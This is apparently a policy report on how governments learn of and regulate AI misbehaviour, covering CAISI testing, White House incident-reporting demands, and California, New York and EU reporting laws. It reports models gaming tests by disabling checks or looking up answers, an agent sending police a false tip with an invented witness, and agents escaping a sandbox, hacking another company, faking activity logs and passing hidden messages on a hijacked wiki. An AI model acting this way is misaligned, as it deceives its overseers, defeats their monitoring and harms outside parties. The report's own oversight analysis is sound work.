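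Misbehavior appeared in CAISI's results by accident, as a problem with its measurements. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman wrote for CAISI that the center had built an AI tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating, and that staff then checked each successful case by hand. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers set it up, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

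| Test | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking puzzles | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench: attacks using known flaws | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are small, but they are averages over several models. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* attributes all five cases of disabled or specially adapted code on SWE-bench to one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The five cases are 1 percent of the 498 tasks it attempted. On Cybench, two OpenAI models found answers online, GPT-5 three times and o3 once. The rate on CVE-Bench is high because models from both OpenAI and Anthropic exploited loopholes in particular tasks.

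Failed attempts were much more common. In Cybench, a model has to find a secret string hidden in a software system. All 14 models in the analysis tried to guess the string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Some models also tried to change the tests that would grade their work, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. If CAISI had reported only successful cheating, its readers would have had little idea how often the models tried.

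Whether this counts as misbehavior depends on what the models had been told. CAISI had given them internet access on SWE-bench to install software. A model that used it to read the official fix defeated the purpose of the test but may not have broken a rule. Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators put clear rules in their prompts, which suggests that some of CAISI's prompts were unclear. The disabled checks are a stronger case of misbehavior, because o4-mini was given a bug to fix and submitted code that switched off the check that revealed it.

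CAISI found all of this by reviewing records it had collected for other purposes, so its original results may have overstated some models' abilities. The study shows that a center focused on capabilities can detect misbehavior if it keeps its transcripts and searches them. It does not show whether a model would sabotage its work or hide what it was doing, which UK AISI has tested directly. In October 2026 CAISI helped write the federal guidance on control incidents, which covers how companies should handle them but does not add misbehavior to CAISI's tests.

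### After a bad result

CAISI cannot order a developer to change or withhold a model. It can share its findings with the developer, hoping for what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", and with other agencies. Until 2026 it could also publish them.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new executive order. The pause was still in force in November, according to ABC News, three months after the White House finalized its framework. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

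The government does have a way to stop a release, and used it that same month. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company claimed it could jailbreak Anthropic's Mythos 5, meaning it could get around the model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, but Anthropic did not. The Commerce Department then required a license to export the models or transfer them within the country.

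On June 12 Anthropic disabled access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in response to a government order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not made the order public. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the restriction two weeks later, allowing listed trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption for employees suggests that the original order had affected Anthropic's internal work as well as its customers.

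The reported trigger was another company's claim about weak safeguards, not misbehavior, but the episode is still likely to affect how developers treat the channel. Testing is voluntary, but the department that houses CAISI can cut off users' access to a model if it hears something alarming. That power gives officials real influence over a company that ignores a serious finding. It also gives companies a reason to withhold embarrassing transcripts, particularly since no published rule sets out which findings would lead to a restriction.

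CAISI's independence is also in question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president would give the center more influence and perhaps more money.

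### Public-records law

Anyone can request federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but four of its nine exemptions could cover most of what a developer gives CAISI or the NSA.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, which would include the NSA's benchmark and probably its results. Exemption 3 protects material that another law keeps secret, and a 1959 law broadly protects information about the NSA's activities. The two exemptions often overlap. In *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), as summarized by the Department of Justice, the court found that both depended on whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. One of the records in dispute was a letter from two senators that the intelligence office had partly withheld.

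Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019, when it ruled that a company need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption applies if the company normally keeps the information private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private too. A nondisclosure term in a testing agreement would help establish that promise. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, such as officials' drafts and advice on how to respond to a test result.

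As in Britain, it is less clear whether the exemption for outsiders' information covers transcripts that the government's own testers produced. A developer could argue that it does, because the transcripts reveal how its unreleased product works. Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a requester might at least get a count of tests or a general description of a failure.

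In August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked the administration for its unpublished AI testing framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies. It sued on September 1, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names as defendants two White House offices, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A request for a transcript of a particular model misbehaving would probably fare worse, because test results are usually more sensitive than the rules of the process, which Protect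 Democracy had requested.

### What Congress can ask for

Freedom of Information Act exemptions do not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. A committee can demand documents, hear classified evidence in private and issue subpoenas. Individual members have much less power and usually depend on the agency's willingness to answer.

Members of both parties have asked about CAISI's silence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, praising the center's public comparisons of American and Chinese models and urging them to let it publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department, objecting that the center was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models could manipulate what users read (Khanna, *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI*,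 2026). Both letters put much of their emphasis on Chinese competition, and CAISI could satisfy both members and still keep its findings about American models private.

Commerce has a poor record of answering such requests. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the department had not produced "a single responsive document" or formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not link the complaint specifically to CAISI, but the committee oversees NIST. Lofgren set a deadline of November 6, but as a member of the minority she could not issue a subpoena.

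Congress could also require testing before release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members consider whether to do so, and cites a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require it for certain systems. In the meantime, a committee could subpoena developers for internal test logs that CAISI has never seen, since all five companies with CAISI agreements are American or have American parents.

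## Reporting incidents to the US federal government

Testing agreements let officials examine a model around the time of its release. They cover much less of what happens later inside the company, when staff use the model or test it further. In the autumn of 2026, the White House began to demand that developers report such events afterward, and these reports became a federal channel separate from testing.

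One of the cases behind the demand shows why testing could not have replaced incident reporting. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company had released the model in 2025, so it was far too late for a pre-release test. A test of hacking ability would not have caught the problem either, because filling in a public web form takes no hacking skill.

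### Before the demand

Through the summer of 2026, developers largely decided for themselves whom to tell about incidents. Anthropic notified the organizations whose systems its models had broken into, and OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach in late August.

The administration's new testing framework did not change this arrangement. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased research model, was one such incident. The few companies the White House had consulted were "essentially relying on memory" of what the framework contained.

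Members of Congress who wanted to know more had to write to the companies. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pressed Anthropic about the break-ins it had disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter, his office repeated a question from August 10 that the company's reply had not addressed. It asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at Irregular, a security company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for checking the logs. The office also asked what had happened to the research model involved in one of the incidents, and whether Anthropic would delay comparable training runs until METR had finished its review, as OpenAI had delayed its largest planned run while checking its safeguards.

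A standard incident form would cover much of this, including when the first warning sign appeared, who was watching, and what the company had shut down since. Without such a form, Casar had to think of the questions himself, and Anthropic could leave one unanswered.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. Trump called it a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves and said it was "morally binding", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

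Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, counts six frontier developers as parties to the accord. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, names five: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It reports that the accord endorses independent audits and safety precautions covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The audits are the most relevant to misbehavior because an auditor with enough access can read logs that the company would not have thought to share.

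Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force the following week (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force is supposed to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

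Ferguson's role makes it awkward for a developer to report an incident to the task force, because he also heads the FTC, which can sue businesses over unfair or deceptive practices and might sue the developer.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic gave the task force a first case five days after the task force was formed. In a report published on October 9, Anthropic sorted its models' unintended actions into four categories. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

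Outsiders know the most about two cases in which Claude submitted forms: the 20 visa applications on the State Department's website and the tip to Philadelphia police. The dates below come from the agencies' accounts, the task force's statement and Anthropic's report.

| | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts | One in May, 19 in August | July 18 |
| Anthropic discovers it | Late September | September 28 |
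| Anthropic tells the affected agency | October 8 | October 7 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 | October 9 |

Philadelphia police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. For the first 72 of those days, Anthropic did not know about it. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", which combines two problems that need different remedies. A rule that companies must report immediately could have shortened only the nine days between discovery and notice. Shortening the first 72 days would have required better monitoring. In the visa case, the application from May similarly went unnoticed for about four months or longer.

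Anthropic may have spent some of the nine days looking for similar cases, since it contacted the police and the State Department within a day of each other. But it did not need to finish such a search before telling the police about a false statement in a murder case.

#### Differences between the accounts

Anthropic's and the State Department's accounts of the visa applications are compatible, but the department's is more specific. Anthropic's report did not name the agencies involved. In *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), a State Department official gave the number of applications, the months and the type of visa, and said that the model had used a form open to the public.

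The names soon became public. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* carried the police's account before Anthropic's report came out, and the State Department's account appeared the same day. An agency that receives a confidential notice can publish what the company leaves out.

Anthropic explained that the police tip happened while Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The police instead talked about the consequences, including those for the grieving families and investigators who depend on accurate information.

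Anthropic's explanation is a gap in the instructions. That explains why the model filled in the form, but not why it falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The instructions quoted in Anthropic's report give no reason for the model to invent a witness.

Anthropic judged that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for these two, but the company deserves little credit for it. Homicide detectives never saw the tip because the police website flagged it as spam, and officials did not explain why, according to ABC News. A more convincing tip might have taken up days of detectives' time.

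The task force used harsher language than either agency. Its leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic had one. But after that statement, the next company has to consider that officials may describe its voluntary report as an admission of fraud.

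Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. In October the public had to assemble one from a company report, a police statement, an unnamed official's remarks and a White House statement.

Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

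### "Not optional"

The task force's leaders responded to Anthropic's disclosure with a statement to the whole industry. They said companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat. They said this process was "not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". Curi and colleagues, who printed the full text, note that the administration's approach to AI regulation had until then been nominally voluntary.

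The legal basis for the demand is weak. The leaders cited the government's responsibility to protect its systems, sensitive information, national security and the American people. They also cited the "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with the frontier companies, evidently the September accord. They named no statute or regulation and quoted no clause of the memorandum that requires notice. A national security interest does not create a legal duty by itself, though it may be a good reason for Congress to create one. The accord is nonbinding, so it cannot oblige the companies that signed it to report, let alone the other AI companies to which the White House also applied its demand.

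The leaders said that late notice and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", but they did not state a penalty. A developer could still reasonably fear export controls like the ones Anthropic faced in June, either after a bad report or after officials found out about an incident it had kept quiet. Without published penalties, it cannot compare the two risks.

The scope of the demand is also unclear, because the statement does not define an incident or set a threshold of severity. If the demand covers all of the tens of thousands of episodes that companies and researchers were investigating in September, the task force would receive more reports than it could read. If it covers only events that affect outsiders, the task force would not learn of an agent that tried and failed to disable its own monitoring.

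#### A demand for publicity

The task force's leaders told Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". A demand for public disclosure is unusual for a national security channel, and the administration was keeping its own testing framework secret at the time.

It also conflicts with one of Anthropic's reasons for leaving out details, that they could expose weaknesses in the affected organizations' systems. The leaders made no exception for flaws that an agency had yet to fix. A workable rule would probably need one, because a hasty disclosure could show attackers where to look. It would probably also need a date after which the company must publish the rest, or the company could cite security indefinitely.

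The leaders also did not call for an independent investigation. GovAI considers thorough investigations essential to understanding why AI systems misbehave. It argues that the voluntary investigations in 2026, including those after the Hugging Face breach, left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. Under the task force's terms, the company that made the mistake would still write the only detailed account of it.

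### The agencies' reporting practices

On October 16, a week after the task force's statement, three federal agencies published their guidance on control incidents. Of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA set out, the last three deal with reporting:

- **Coordinate with affected parties.** These are the people and organizations whose systems or work the agent touched. In October they included the State Department and the Philadelphia police, who needed to know which submissions to disregard.
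- **Notify government.** The guidance lists this separately from contacting affected parties, although the two can overlap. The State Department was an affected party that happened to be part of the government. The Super Intelligence Force had no forms to discard and received notice as an overseer.
- **Share information publicly.** Other developers and the public can then learn from an incident that did not involve them. Anthropic's October report did this, with the names removed.

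Anthropic followed the same order in its disclosure, which came a week before the guidance. It told the police on October 7 and the State Department on October 8, and apparently contacted the task force on October 9, the day it published. This order makes sense when an affected party can still limit the damage. It also means the White House may hear of an incident after a city police department does.

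An earlier practice, on preparing the organization and its staff, covers some of the groundwork for reporting. The agencies recommend that companies include reporting in their drills and set up a channel for outsiders to alert them to something their agent has done.

A channel for outsiders to report incidents to a developer helps only if they can tell that an AI agent was involved and whose it was. Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system from July 18, but it read like a message from a nervous member of the public, so they had no reason to call Anthropic. Only the developer can make the connection in cases like this, so a duty to notify is of little use unless developers must also monitor their agents.

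The task force and the agencies asked for overlapping things on different terms:

| | Task force statement, October 9 | Agencies' practices, October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "Not optional" | Voluntary |
| Who should report | All AI companies | Mainly organizations that train or test highly capable agents |
| What to report | "Incidents involving their models" | Control incidents, as the guidance defines them |
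| Severity | No threshold | Each organization sets its own criteria for now |

The agencies' examples of what a control incident could involve include unauthorized communications with outsiders, and the false tip, a made-up witness statement to the police, fits that description well. But a control incident also has to involve "significant" actions, and a company could decide that a message in a spam folder was not significant. The company would then have no control incident to report under the guidance, though the task force's wording would still cover the tip.

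### The charter and the planned reporting system

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes on February 12, 2027.

The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". Misbehavior falls under the third. The June executive order on testing based its threshold on hacking ability alone, so the new report may give officials a broader view of what can go wrong with a model.

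The meeting produced no legal duty to report, although the leaders had said six days earlier that notice was not optional. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. They turned instead to the practical arrangements.

Michael got the job of designing the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues". The named examples fit security incidents better than misbehavior. The visa applications involved no jailbreak or hack, so they would probably count as "other issues". If the eventual form only has boxes for attacks and break-ins, companies may not think to report an agent that deceived its operator or ignored an order to stop.

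A Pentagon official is also a delicate choice to receive this material because the Defense Department buys AI systems and, according to ABC News, had earlier given Anthropic an ultimatum over its technology. A company in a dispute with the department might hesitate to send it transcripts of its model misbehaving. But the Pentagon has experience with classified information and serious technical failures that the White House largely lacks.

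Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a separate working group on the accord. Daws adds that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Companies might be more candid with their own organization, but officials would then depend on it to pass on the worst cases.

### A softer approach in November

By mid-November, the task force had advised federal agencies at a closed meeting to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent. Officials worried that existing standards for taking regulatory action were out of date and discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent is a weak source and gives two dates for the meeting, November 14 and the preceding Thursday, so the details of the advice may be wrong.

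The advice resembles a safe harbor, a rule that protects those who report an event from some or all penalties for it. But a company could not rely on the advice as it could on a law, because each agency would decide how to carry it out, and advice to federal regulators does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. An outside group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

Mandatory notice also contradicts the October statement, because it is hard to see which reports would then be voluntary enough to earn protection. On the most generous reading, any report made before an official asks for it would count. That would at least give a company that has found an old incident in its logs a reason to report it within the year.

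It is less clear whether agencies should protect a company that took months to notice its own incident. Protecting every company could reward poor monitoring, since a developer that rarely checks its transcripts would get the same protection as a careful one. But if protection depended on prompt detection, a company might hide its oldest cases. The advice, as Emergent describes it, does not address this.

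The reporting system was still unfinished. At the November meeting, Michael discussed continuing work with AI companies on standard protocols. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still described reporting as the companies' own decision. Some developers already had separate duties under state and European law. At the federal level, a company that found misbehavior in its logs at the start of December had an order to report it immediately and guidance on how to prepare, but it had to decide for itself whether the event was serious enough to report and which officials to call.

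## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

California and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York will from January 1, 2027. Unlike the White House's October demand, these laws define a reportable incident, set a deadline and carry fines. They also keep the reports confidential. But the definitions are narrow, and much of the misbehavior that companies disclosed in 2026 falls outside at least one of them.

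### The laws side by side

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, after California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one, which is closer to California's law, in March 2026. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

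The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the full code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
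|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model; catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
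| Training, testing and internal use | Included, except deception in a test designed to provoke it | Same as California | Included in the code, but some lawyers say the Act exempts research before release |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
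| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Confidentiality rules in the Act |
| Later publication | Yearly report with anonymized, combined data, from 2027 | Similar yearly report, from 2028 | None required for incident reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
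| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in annual sales up to €600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single missed report. California's fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller company that trains a large enough model must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. In New York, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) also limits fines to developers above the revenue threshold and rules out private lawsuits under the Act.

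The deadlines all start when the developer learns of an incident, rather than when the model acts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one did. The EU deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Like the White House's demand for immediate notice, these deadlines therefore do nothing to speed up detection.

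The EU reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

Reports under the EU code have to be more detailed than California's, too. California's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The first EU report must also cover the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must file a final report that analyzes the cause, including the inputs to the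 model and any safeguards that failed.

### When a model deceives its developer

Three of the four reporting triggers in California and New York require actual harm. Harm counts as "catastrophic" if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The triggers for stolen models and loss of control require a death or injury, a condition added by late amendments to SB 53, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

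The remaining trigger is the only one that directly addresses misbehavior. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same wording for New York, and Illinois has also adopted the definition.

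The exception for tests is reasonable because, without it, a company that looked hard for deception would have to file more reports than one that never looked. But the exception keeps some of the best evidence out of the required reports. UK AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview often misrepresented its reasoning about sabotage came from such a test, and a developer that got the same result in its own test would not have to tell California.

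The EU code defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. This definition is broader than the American wording. But deception isn't on the code's list of events with a reporting deadline, so a company has to report it only if it leads to a serious incident.

California and the EU can therefore treat the same incident differently. Suppose an agent working inside a company deletes part of its activity record to hide a forbidden action, and nobody is harmed. The company might have to report this to California but would have no clear deadline in the EU. If the agent instead breaks into another company's servers without hiding anything, and the damage is modest, the EU code sets a five-day reporting deadline and California requires no report.

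### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing.

These summaries are the closest thing in US law to a regular briefing on misbehavior. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Officials could therefore learn from a summary, before anyone is hurt, that a model keeps evading its monitors.

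However, the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessment behind it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if the duty to report depends on having done an assessment, companies have a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 gives the state some protection against a dishonest summary by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would probably cover lies but not careless assessments.

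Within California's Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. SB 53 lets the office or the attorney general send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the provision doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of limit confusing, since the federal government is usually better placed than a state to deal with threats to national security. New York's office can pass summaries to other government bodies, and it must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one.

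The public is unlikely ever to see the summaries that companies submit to California. The state's yearly report will cover critical safety incidents but not the summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense for a weakness the company hasn't fixed yet but is less convincing for a summary several years old, and the exemption has no end date.

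In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. A separate EU regulation lets people request documents from the Commission, which can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation. Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with authorities outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to learn what developers have told Brussels.

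Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether companies are obeying the law. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The yearly report may help, but an anonymized count of zero could mean that nothing reportable happened or that nobody reported it.

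Governments may also learn about AI misbehavior from employees. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and report it to the attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't protect them for going to the press.

### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious test of these laws so far came in July 2026. OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox whose only way out was through an internal service that fetched software packages.

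KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts OpenAI's explanation that the models found an unknown flaw in the service and moved from machine to machine inside the company's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

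In late August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the review to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

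#### California and New York

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and thought the exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. (KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running is therefore too broad.) They were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, since public reports didn't mention an attempt to hide. They expected the condition about catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet.

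At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood published their findings later that month. The faked logs and secret messages they reported are much better evidence of deception than anything public before then. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the faked logs.

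The condition about catastrophic risk still leaves room for disagreement. SB 53's definition of that risk includes models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the law also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and an official could reasonably think that agents trying to cheat on a test didn't demonstrate that risk. The case was closer than Snow's answer suggested. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can sue for fines under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack.

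If New York's law had been in force, OpenAI would have faced the same doubtful definition with a much shorter deadline. One advantage of New York's law is that the state's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) mentions information from after an incident, so the office could ask for an analysis of the cause without a new law.

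State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Unlike SB 53, it would have required yearly outside audits.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants better cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Even if it does, the breach exposed a gap in the law.

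#### The European Union

The EU code fits the breach much better because its five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI knew by July 21 that its models were responsible, so a first report under the code would have been due by July 26. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the Act didn't require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

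The notice became part of a longer exchange with the Commission. On July 31, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

### EU enforcement since August 2026

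The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine companies for breaking the rules, refusing to take corrective measures, or giving it incomplete information. Neither California's emergency office nor CAISI has powers like these.

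In a second OpenAI incident, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, after outside researchers had found it. Two days later, the European Commission said it had received an incident report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

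The Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI sent the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the date matters under a rule against "undue delay", especially since OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before they confirmed it publicly. But the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it isn't clear that any of the code's deadlines applied. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers exposed the incident.

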